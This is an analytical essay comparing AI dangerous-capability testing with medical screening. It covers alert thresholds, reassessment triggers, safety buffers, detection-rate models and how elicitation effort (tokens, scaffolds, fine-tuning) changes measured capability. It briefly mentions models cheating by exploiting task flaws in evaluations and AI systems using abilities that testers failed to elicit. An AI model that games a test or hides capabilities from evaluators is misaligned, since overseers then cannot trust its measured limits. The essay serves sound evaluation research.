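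AI developers can investigate more directly because they can keep old versions of a model. If a new version turns out to be dangerous, the developer can run the same tests, with the same tools, on the version it cleared earlier. If the old version also shows the capability, the last assessment missed it. GPT-4 Turbo's low score on Meta's hacking tests was such a miss, since Glazunov and Brand raised the score without changing the model. If the old version fails, the capability is probably new, though the testers may still have failed to elicit it from the old version.

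An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when someone outside the company releases better tools for it. Keeping old versions helps here too, but only if the developer retests them with the new tools.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) accounts for the time between tests. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each of the company's main capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The alert threshold is meant to warn that a model may reach the Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment. The time a series of models spends between the two thresholds is like the silent phase of a disease, and the company can use it to prepare safeguards.

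A new frontier model gets the full assessment, called a critical capability assessment, before its first release outside the company. The company may make an exception for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for specific threats and are meant to give the model the tools and computing power that real users would give it.

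The company first gives later versions a less intensive check for material changes in capability, usually after a round of post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Staff compare the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores with those of the last fully assessed version. They may also run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the capability threshold.

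A new full assessment is required only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one prevents small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a rise of 10 points triggers a full assessment and each version scores three points more than the one before. The fourth version after a full assessment would score 12 points more than the assessed version and trigger another assessment. A developer that compared each version only with its predecessor would see a rise of three points each time and never order one.

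The change check is itself a first-stage test, and it can miss a narrow skill that a version gains through specialised training. The light-weight evaluations are more likely to reveal such a skill, but the framework makes them optional.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), written under an earlier version of the framework, gives an example of the change check. The company ran its full set of tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on an earlier version of the model. It found no material change in the final version, ran limited extra tests as a precaution, and decided not to repeat the full assessment.

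The report also describes an alert in cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold, but the company concluded that none had reached the capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but solved none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. The alert gave the company time to put safeguards in place, but three alerts without a confirmed danger could also mean the alert threshold was too low.

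Version 3.1 adds Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches one may already pose this smaller danger, whereas reaching an alert threshold indicates that a larger danger may be approaching.

### Moving the threshold after an alarm

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan, which usually includes stronger safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model still far from the capability threshold, the plan may include changing the alert threshold so that the safety buffer "remains appropriate".

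There is a good case for allowing this, because developers set alert thresholds before they know how much danger a particular score represents, and a full assessment gives them better evidence. A threshold that every new version exceeds also doesn't help them decide which versions need attention.

But repeatedly raising the alert threshold can use up the buffer. Suppose the threshold is 60 and models become dangerous at 90, though nobody knows that limit. A model scores 62, experts correctly clear it, and the developer raises the threshold to 72. The next model scores 74 and is also harmless, so the threshold rises to 84. A third harmless model scores 86, and the threshold rises to 96. Every clearance was correct, but the next model can now score above 90 without triggering an alert.

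The developer set each new alert threshold ten points above the latest model's score, when it should have set it a safe distance below the capability threshold. If the developer can't estimate where the capability threshold falls on the test, one clean assessment justifies only a small increase in the alert threshold. A harder test would often be better than a higher alert threshold, especially when models already solve 11 of 12 challenges.

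The Gemini biology results show how hard it is for outsiders to distinguish recalibration from drift. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold. Further analysis showed that it had not. The company then revised its framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to capability alone. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it scored better than Deep Think on one group of biology benchmarks and about the same on a virology test.

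The new rules may well be better, since red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. The company also kept its safeguards in place. But the alarm stopped going off while some of the scores it was meant to track were rising.

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn of "motivated reasoning", in which a developer facing a deadline dismisses an early warning as a false positive and then tries to justify the dismissal. It may even design new tests to do so. Outside review would help, but in the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the AI policy group GovAI criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment. The framework doesn't specify when outside experts must be involved or who can block a release. A developer could reduce motivated reasoning by publishing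 each change to an alert threshold, with its reasons, before testing the next model.

### Choosing when to test again

Google DeepMind's framework ties new assessments to changes in the model and sets no fixed interval. Anthropic has tried other triggers, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). From October 2024, the company required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

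The compute limit shortens the interval when progress is fast. If effective compute doubles every two months, it reaches the limit after four months. The six-month limit covers improvements that are made after the main training run and may use little extra compute.

The time limit had previously been three months. Anthropic lengthened it because frequent assessments left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. The cancer example shows this trade-off between frequency and thoroughness. A test with 90% sensitivity given every two years misses 5.5% of cancers. If annual testing were so rushed that sensitivity fell to 50%, it would miss 12.5%, even if errors were independent from one test to the next.

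Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish such an analysis within 30 days.

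| Policy | What triggers an assessment or report | What it might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | A sudden gain before either limit |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A new frontier model, or a material capability change in a later version | A narrow skill, or better outside tools for an unchanged model |
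| Anthropic, July 2026 | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Several small gains between reports |

The July schedule applies to published risk analyses, not to every test. Anthropic also publishes a system card, or safety report, with each release. A risk analysis can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in one for about seven months.

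Small improvements can also fail to trigger the extra analysis. A system card that analyses the relevant risks raises the baseline against which Anthropic compares the next model, so a series of modest releases might never include one that counts as significantly more capable. The regular reports limit how long this can continue. In them, Anthropic must also review certain decisions to use models internally between reports, much as a cancer screening programme reviews cancers diagnosed between screenings.

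Medical screening is repeated at fixed intervals because nobody knows when a tumour will start to grow. An AI developer knows when it trains a model or adds a tool, so it can test after each change. METR's template for companies behind the frontier has them test both during development and before release. But a developer may not know when outsiders have found a better way to use an unchanged model. The best rule therefore requires a new assessment after changes and sets a maximum time between assessments.

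A developer can also act on a forecast. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI systems that double the pace of AI progress, and the company may treat it as met if it expects that doubling to happen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the system card for its newest model had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Acting on the forecast gives the company more time to prepare than waiting for a model to fail a test, but it risks preparing too early.

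### How large a safety buffer

A developer can estimate a safety buffer by adding three allowances:

safety buffer = (growth per month × months until the next test) + measurement error + elicitation allowance

Suppose a model's score could rise by five points a month and the next test is four months away. The developer allows another six points for measurement error and ten for users who might get more out of the model than its testers did. The buffer is then 20 + 6 + 10, or 36 points. If the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 80, the cutoff should be 44.

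A model that scores 43 today could have a true score of 49, given measurement error, and a skilled user could raise that to 59. Four months of growth would then take it to 79, just below the capability threshold.

| Growth per month | Months between tests | Safety buffer | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 points | 2 | 26 | 54 |
| 10 points | 4 | 56 | 24 |
| 10 points | 2 | 36 | 44 |

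If growth doubles, the developer can either lower the cutoff by 20 points or test twice as often. Google DeepMind provides for both responses when progress is too fast for its existing buffer.

The growth allowance should also cover the time needed to prepare safeguards, unless the developer is willing to hold the model back until they are ready. If preparation takes two months after a flag, the buffer in the first row of the table rises from 36 to 46 points.

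Growth and weak elicitation both lead the developer to underestimate what a model will be able to do, so it makes sense to add their allowances, even though the worst cases might not coincide. Only the measurement error could go either way, and leaving it out would lower the total by just six points.

The growth estimate is less certain. A five-point rise near the middle of a benchmark may represent a different gain in ability from a five-point rise near the top. Models can also improve in jumps. A new version might score 20 points higher at once, even if the average over four months is five points a month. For such a model, the buffer has to cover the largest likely jump, or the developer has to test the new version before anyone uses it.

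Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic had already dropped its requirement for a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine the right distance. It replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect results.

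That was a fair criticism of a single fixed number, but informal estimates are harder for outsiders to check. A developer could publish the three allowances with a range for each. Outsiders could then question the assumed growth rate, for instance, without guessing how the company set its cutoff.

### The highest level detected

Bova and colleagues model how far testing can lag behind an AI system's true level of danger. They place all dangers on a single scale and assume that tests never give false positives. The highest level the tests detect, ŷ, is therefore a lower bound on the true level, y.

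The quality of the tests can vary along the scale. At each level u, a detection rate r(u) describes how readily the tests reveal a danger of that level when they have found nothing higher. The probability that the highest detected level is no higher than ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral taken from ŷ to y

The formula gives the chance that every test between ŷ and y misses the danger. If we divide that part of the scale into thin slices of width du, the tests in each slice detect the danger with probability r(u) du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u) du. Multiplying the miss probabilities across all the slices gives the exponential.

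If the detection rate is a constant k and the model is high on the scale, the tests underestimate the danger by about 1/k levels on average. They have a 5% chance of underestimating it by more than about 3/k levels. A buffer of 1.5 levels would therefore cover 95% of cases at a rate of 2, but at a rate of 0.5 the buffer would have to be six levels, which leaves little room on a ten-level scale.

In the model, testing can fail in two ways. The first is bias, a growing gap between the true danger and the tests' estimate of it. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula makes it negative, because the estimate can't exceed the true danger. The second is late detection of an AI model that has crossed the capability threshold.

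In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the capability threshold is at 5, and the true danger rises by one level per time step. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results for stronger and weaker tests. They also consider a rate that falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for the worst dangers.

| Detection rate | Average underestimate at level 10 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
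|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 levels | Under 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | 2.0 levels | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 3.6 levels | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 4.6 levels | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The average delay is misleading on its own. For the weaker tests, it falls from 1.5 to 1.3 steps when testing gets worse, because undetected crossings don't count towards it. A developer that studied only the dangers it had found could be misled in the same way.

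Tests below the capability threshold show how close a model is getting, as an alert threshold requires. Tests above it make a crossing more likely to be noticed, because a model that has passed level 5 may go undetected at 5.1 but be detected at 6. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Testing only near the frontier lets the underestimate grow, and testing only far above it gives the developer little warning.

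Their model also implies that repeating the same tests on an unchanged AI model reveals nothing new, because they assume that a set of tests that misses a danger once will always miss it. For the same reason, when a more capable version arrives, only the tests for newly reachable levels can add information. This assumption is stricter than the one in the cancer example, where a second test had an independent chance of finding a missed tumour. It is closer to the case of the repeated stool test, which missed the same cancer both times.

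The model's least realistic assumption is that a single scale covers every danger. An AI model might reach level 7 in hacking and level 5 in biology, and if testers detected the 7, the single score would hide that the biology tests had found nothing. A developer could use a separate scale for each danger, but might then overlook an AI that is moderately capable in several areas and dangerous because it can combine them. The detection rates are also hard to estimate. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer them from the published test results of METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

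## Why a capability is elicited and a disease is detected

Bova and colleagues give every AI system a true level of danger, which tests either detect or overlook. Screening theory treats a tumour in the same way. The main objection to applying that theory to AI is that a model has no single level of ability waiting for a test to find it, because what it can do depends on how hard somebody works to get it to perform. The argument has four steps:

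1. A medical test has a meaningful sensitivity because the patient's condition stays the same during the test and staff follow a standard procedure.
2. An AI model's performance depends on effort, which includes prompts, tools, further training and computing time.
3. After release, other people may put in more effort than the testers did.
4. A cheap test of an AI model therefore has no stable sensitivity of its own.

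If this is right, most of the formulas for combined error, cutoffs and audits may not apply, because they require a value for the first test's sensitivity.

### Performance as a function of effort

Let e be the effort that somebody puts into a model, measured for simplicity in money, and let C(e) be the best performance they could get for that much. METR (2026) uses the same kind of function, score against spending, to compare ways of measuring AI ability. If T is the capability threshold on the same scale, a test misses a dangerous model when

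C(test effort) < T ≤ C(real-world effort)

The elicitation gap is C(real-world effort) − C(test effort), where C is the capability that can be elicited with a given amount of available effort. C can't fall as available effort rises, because someone with more effort available can always use less of it.

A tumour is there whether the doctor looks for five minutes or five hours, but whether a model counts as dangerous depends on the real-world effort in the formula. Someone willing to spend what it costs to train a dangerous model from scratch could turn almost any model into one. With no limit on effort, almost every model would therefore be a true case, and screening would serve no purpose. The developer has to specify who is making the effort, such as a government or an amateur with a few thousand dollars.

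Suppose a developer runs one fixed test on 100 models. The figures are invented.

| Real-world effort | Models that reach the capability threshold | Of these, flagged by the test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 10 times as much | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 100 times as much | 45 | 24 | 53% |

Every row has the same models, test and results. The test has a sensitivity only once someone has specified the real-world effort, and that sensitivity changes when attackers become richer or better equipped.

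### Two models with different gaps

A developer can allow for the elicitation gap by adding a fixed number of points to its safety buffer. This works if the gap is about the same for every model. Consider two invented models and a capability threshold of 70:

| | Test effort | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 80 |

If attackers can spend 100 times as much as the testers, A is harmless and B is dangerous. An allowance of 10 points puts the cutoff at 60, which clears both. An allowance of 25 points puts it at 45, which flags A and clears B. An allowance of 30 points puts it at 40, which flags both. No cutoff flags B alone, because B has the lower score.

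The Frontier Model Forum's relative assessments would also fail in this case. A developer that had correctly judged A safe to release would infer from B's lower score that B was safe too, even though B overtakes A at less than five times the test effort.

The example would matter little if real elicitation gaps were small, or if they were large but similar from model to model.

### What extra effort has bought

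The early evidence comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reviews techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser or asking it to reason step by step. The paper compares the gains by estimating how much more training computation an unimproved model would have needed to do equally well. Toolformer, for example, was a small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

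Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains depended heavily on the task. One method of training models to follow instructions matched a more than 3,900-fold increase in training computation on that task, but gave no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

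Better tools also explain most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement on Meta's hacking tests from the same period. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the model scored 71% on a single attempt with those tools, so repeated attempts added only the last 29 points.

#### Computing time

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, each tried every task ten times. In half of those runs, the model learned after each answer whether it was right. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run.

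| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

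Testers already use generous limits for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, which partly explains the small gains there. On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro also varied between models, with a reported spread of 10 or 11 points on either side of the average. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so solving one more adds about eight points.

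McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI data on 71 hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. A test with a fixed budget may therefore underrate the newest models most.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. For hacking tasks at 80% reliability, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14.

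AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which is a problem for safety testing because a serious cyberattack is a long task. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

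AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers this simulation and a shorter one of an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the oldest and newest of five models did level off on the corporate network, the oldest at a low level and the newest after completing most of the attack.

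#### Tools and further training

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a full plan before it started.

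On the harder questions, the difference between the best and the worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An allowance based on GPT-5.5 would have been 22 points too small for Opus. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this.

The 28-point figure is uncertain. It excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. The first scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each scaffold organises the work.

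METR (2026) found much smaller differences when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR resampled its results to allow for chance, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in about half of the resamples (50.7%), while GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens with Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. Switching between good scaffolds may therefore improve a model's results very little, even if a badly matched scaffold lowers them a lot.

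The gap also depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that extra spending raised scores on a cyberattack benchmark but did not meaningfully improve scores on a cyberdefense benchmark. A developer that measured the gap on defensive tasks would make too small an allowance for attacks.

Further training can raise a model's score more than extra attempts do. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), the small open model Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of one set of hacking tasks on the first attempt before fine-tuning and 7.7% after it. A second attempt added 1.0 point before fine-tuning and 1.9 points after it, so in this case fine-tuning also increased the gain from trying again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could improve a hacking agent in stages with a small amount of computing. The equivalent of eight hours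 on one Nvidia H100 chip was enough to raise the agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting point.

These studies support the second step of the objection and show that a single allowance won't suit every model and task. They don't document a full reversal like the one between Models A and B. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models usually start higher and improve faster, which widens the gap between models but keeps their order. A reversal on one particular danger is still plausible, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

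### Why success proves more than failure

If a model reaches the capability threshold in a test, anyone who can repeat the testers' method can get the same performance from it. If the model fails, the testers have learned only that it falls below the threshold at the level of effort they used, which is why OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Ruling out the capability would require every method to fail.

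Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set an upper bound on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best elicitation method. That is true of a strict bound, but failing to elicit a dangerous capability is still evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test. If the testers' methods would reveal half of all dangerous models, a failure to elicit the capability lowers that chance to 11%. If they would reveal 95%, it falls to 1.2%. But testers don't know what share of dangerous models their methods would reveal.

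For misuse by people, testers need to get better performance from the model than attackers can, not the highest performance anyone could ever get. Testers can use a version of the model without safety training and fine-tune it for the dangerous task, which customers of a hosted model often can't do. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a government. Testers lose much of their advantage if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

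Even a correct upper bound for one model might not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker could use one model to generate ideas and another, better at execution, to carry them out. Each model could fail at a task when tested alone, while the two together succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart raise a different concern, that AI systems acting on their own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

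### When a high score is misleading

A demonstrated capability is strong evidence only if the model did what the score implies, under conditions an attacker could reproduce. A model may score well because it has already seen the answers. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If testers try many prompts on one set of questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, with independent errors. On 100 questions, the best score will average about 59%. AISI guards against this by using one set of tasks to develop its methods and another to test the model.

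Letting a model submit many answers is realistic only for some dangers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure counts a run as a success if any of its answers was correct. A hacker can often run an attack and see whether it works, so the 25.2-point gain is a reasonable guide for hacking. A novice in a biology laboratory may need weeks to find out that an answer was wrong, and couldn't pick the correct one out of a dozen.

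Models also sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. In its scaffold comparison, METR had a language model search every run for cheating and then reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

The test tasks may also differ from the real threat. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. A model with a four-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only two to six minutes when operating a computer by sight. If an attack required both skills, the software score would greatly overstate the danger.

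Finally, testers can put in more effort than any likely attacker, for example by fine-tuning a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. This causes a false alarm if C(test effort) is at or above T but C(real-world effort) is below it. The capability is real, like an overdiagnosed tumour, but the expected attackers couldn't use it.

### Medical accuracy varies too

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the objection's first step idealises medicine. A medical test's sensitivity depends on who takes it and who gives it, as with the COVID-19 antigen tests and the household questions in Kilifi. Some tests also depend on the patient's effort.

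Sensitivity varies in medicine as well as in AI testing. Epidemiologists report it for a stated procedure and group of patients, and AI developers could report it for a stated level of elicitation effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the related point that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

But the reply removes only part of the difference. When an antigen test misses an infection, a laboratory test can usually show that the person is infected, so researchers can measure how the antigen test's sensitivity varies. A more thorough assessment of an AI model is another round of elicitation, with its own limit. Also, an unchanged AI model can become more dangerous when someone else builds a better scaffold, whereas a better scanner doesn't make a patient's tumour grow.

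### Giving every model the same effort

Another reply is that testers can standardise effort, as laboratories standardise their procedures. AISI did this when it tracked progress in hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A fixed limit makes results easier to compare and gives the test a definite sensitivity for attackers with a stated budget.

However, a standard limit can serve a purpose that conflicts with safety testing. METR notes that a tight limit keeps scores from bunching at the top of a benchmark. Near-perfect scores make progress harder to track, but they are the most important result for somebody deciding whether to release a model. AISI found that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. Even with the limit, two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

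To prevent missed capabilities, the elicitation standard has to match the resources attackers would use. OpenAI's framework aims for this by calling for the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, plus fine-tuning if the company plans to publish the weights. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises developers to consider how many resources their expected attackers would commit, given their other options.

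Developers can easily afford the computing time for this. At the average price AISI paid for its long runs, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, compared with $2 million for the expert assessment in the earlier invented example.

Tools are harder to standardise. Preliminary results suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with one of METR's two general scaffolds and GPT-5 with the other, so using the same scaffold for both would put one at a disadvantage. Giving testers the same money and staff time for each model and letting them choose the method would be fairer. Human ingenuity is the hardest to standardise, because a few testers with a deadline can't try everything that thousands of users will.

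Any such standard also goes out of date. If the price of tokens fell to a tenth, an attacker who could afford ten times the test effort could now afford 100 times, and Model B would go from 60 to 80 without any change to the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers may treat an assessment as valid for a limited time. Standardised effort therefore gives a cheap test a usable sensitivity, but only for named attackers and a limited period.

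### Extrapolating the curve

Testers could also measure a model at several small budgets and project its performance at a large one. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A curve of this kind has the form

C(e) = C(e₀) + b × log₁₀(e ÷ e₀)

where e₀ is a budget the testers have tried and b is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase.

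This would solve the problem of Models A and B. At a tenth of the test effort, A would score 45 and B would score 20. Testers who had both measurements would calculate b as 5 for A and 20 for B. They would then project scores of 60 for A and 80 for B at 100 times the test effort, and flag only B.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, if the capability threshold were a 40% success rate, the model would reach it at roughly 180 million tokens.

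*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives some support to such projections. It compares four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving as the budget grew, but after a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the last. A straight line extended from the middle of such a curve would probably overstate performance at very large budgets, which is the safer mistake for a first-stage test.

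A line fitted to the earliest scores may instead predict too little improvement, because the gains can grow before they shrink. In the extreme case, the early scores are all zero. Before AISI allowed 30 million tokens, no model had completed the 20-hour attack, and a line through those failures would have predicted failure at any token budget. Testers can partly avoid this by counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completed, since that number rises before any attack succeeds.

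Projection also magnifies errors. Suppose testers measure a model at two budgets, one ten times the other, and project to 100 times the larger one. If each score has an independent error of 3 points, the projected score has an error of about 11. Testers can reduce this error by measuring at more budgets and running more attempts, but tests at the largest budgets cost the most.

METR points out that if a model's score stops rising at a fairly low budget, a single score is enough for most purposes. Such a plateau seems to be the strongest evidence of safety, but it may come from the set-up instead of the model. When models received no feedback on FrontierMath, 94% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, and only 6% because it ran out of tokens. More tokens in the same set-up would have helped little, though a different method might have got the model unstuck.

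Dividing the same number of tokens differently can also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 41.7% when a model used all its tokens in one long run, and 60.6% when they split the tokens among ten separate runs and counted a success in any of them. For an attacker who can recognise a correct answer, C(e) should reflect the higher rate, so testers who measured only long runs would be extending the wrong curve.

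Testers who want several points on the curve can save money by truncating one long run at different lengths. METR warns that this isn't quite the same as making separate runs, because an agent told it has a large budget may work differently from the start.

Extrapolation's main limit is that it covers only the kind of effort the testers varied. They can't use a curve of scores against tokens to predict what fine-tuning or a tool that nobody has written yet would add. Even for tokens, AISI lists predicting the results of runs with large budgets from runs with small ones as an open question. It is also trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its budget grows.

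Extrapolation is therefore more useful for flagging a model than for clearing one. A developer could send a model to experts if its projected score at the attackers' budget reached the capability threshold, or if its score was still rising steeply when the test ended. Model B would be sent to experts under that rule, and the extra runs would cost little compared with the experts' time.

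## Medical tests that depend on effort and honesty

Some medical tests work only if the patient tries hard, unlike a scan, which can find a tumour in a patient who is asleep. These tests have a version of the elicitation gap, because a patient who makes little effort can look healthier or sicker than they are. Doctors have rules for deciding whether a patient tried hard enough for the result to count.

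### Exercise stress tests

Doctors use exercise stress tests to look for narrowed arteries in the heart. The patient walks on a treadmill or pedals against a growing load while an electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A narrowed artery may carry enough blood when the heart is resting but not when it is working hard. If the patient stops early, the ECG can therefore look normal even though an artery is narrowed.

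The usual target in an exercise stress test is 85% of the patient's predicted maximum heart rate, which doctors estimate as 220 minus age. A 60-year-old has a predicted maximum of 160 beats a minute and a target of 136. An abnormal recording is a warning at any heart rate, but a normal one may be inconclusive if the patient never reached the target.

Vidal Cortinas, Beretta and colleagues (2015), in *New Exercise-Dipyridamole Combined Test for Nuclear Cardiology in Insufficient Effort*, cite an earlier study in which heart scans taken during exercise had a sensitivity of 93% in patients who exercised enough and 71% in those who didn't. Adding dipyridamole, a drug that widens the heart's arteries without effort from the patient, brought sensitivity to 89%. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease before the scan and specificity is 90% in both cases, a normal scan lowers that chance to about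 2% after enough exercise, but only to about 7% after too little.

The CE-MARC study shows how much depends on what doctors do with inconclusive results. *Diagnostic and prognostic comparison of stress electrocardiogram, cardiovascular magnetic resonance* covers 580 of its patients who had both an exercise ECG and an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that served as the reference standard. The published accuracy figures imply this split:

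| Exercise ECG | Patients | With diseased arteries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 251 | 153 | 61% |
| Inconclusive | 256 | 66 | 26% |
| Negative | 73 | 5 | 7% |

Before the test, 39% of these patients had the disease. A negative result lowered that to 7%, but an inconclusive one lowered it only to 26%. The test's sensitivity is 68% if inconclusive results are counted as negative and 97% if they are left out. The higher figure excludes 66 of the 71 patients whose disease the test failed to find. More than a third of those who exercised did not reach the target heart rate, which probably explains many of the inconclusive results.

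Almaadawy, Uretsky and colleagues (2024) call the target heart rate arbitrary in *Target Heart Rate Formulas for Exercise Stress Testing*. Maximum heart rate can differ by 20 to 30 beats a minute between people of the same age, and some common heart drugs lower it by 10 to 15. Reaching the target also doesn't prove full effort. In a study of 238 patients, only about half of those who reached it were exercising at their maximum, according to measurements of the gases in their breath.

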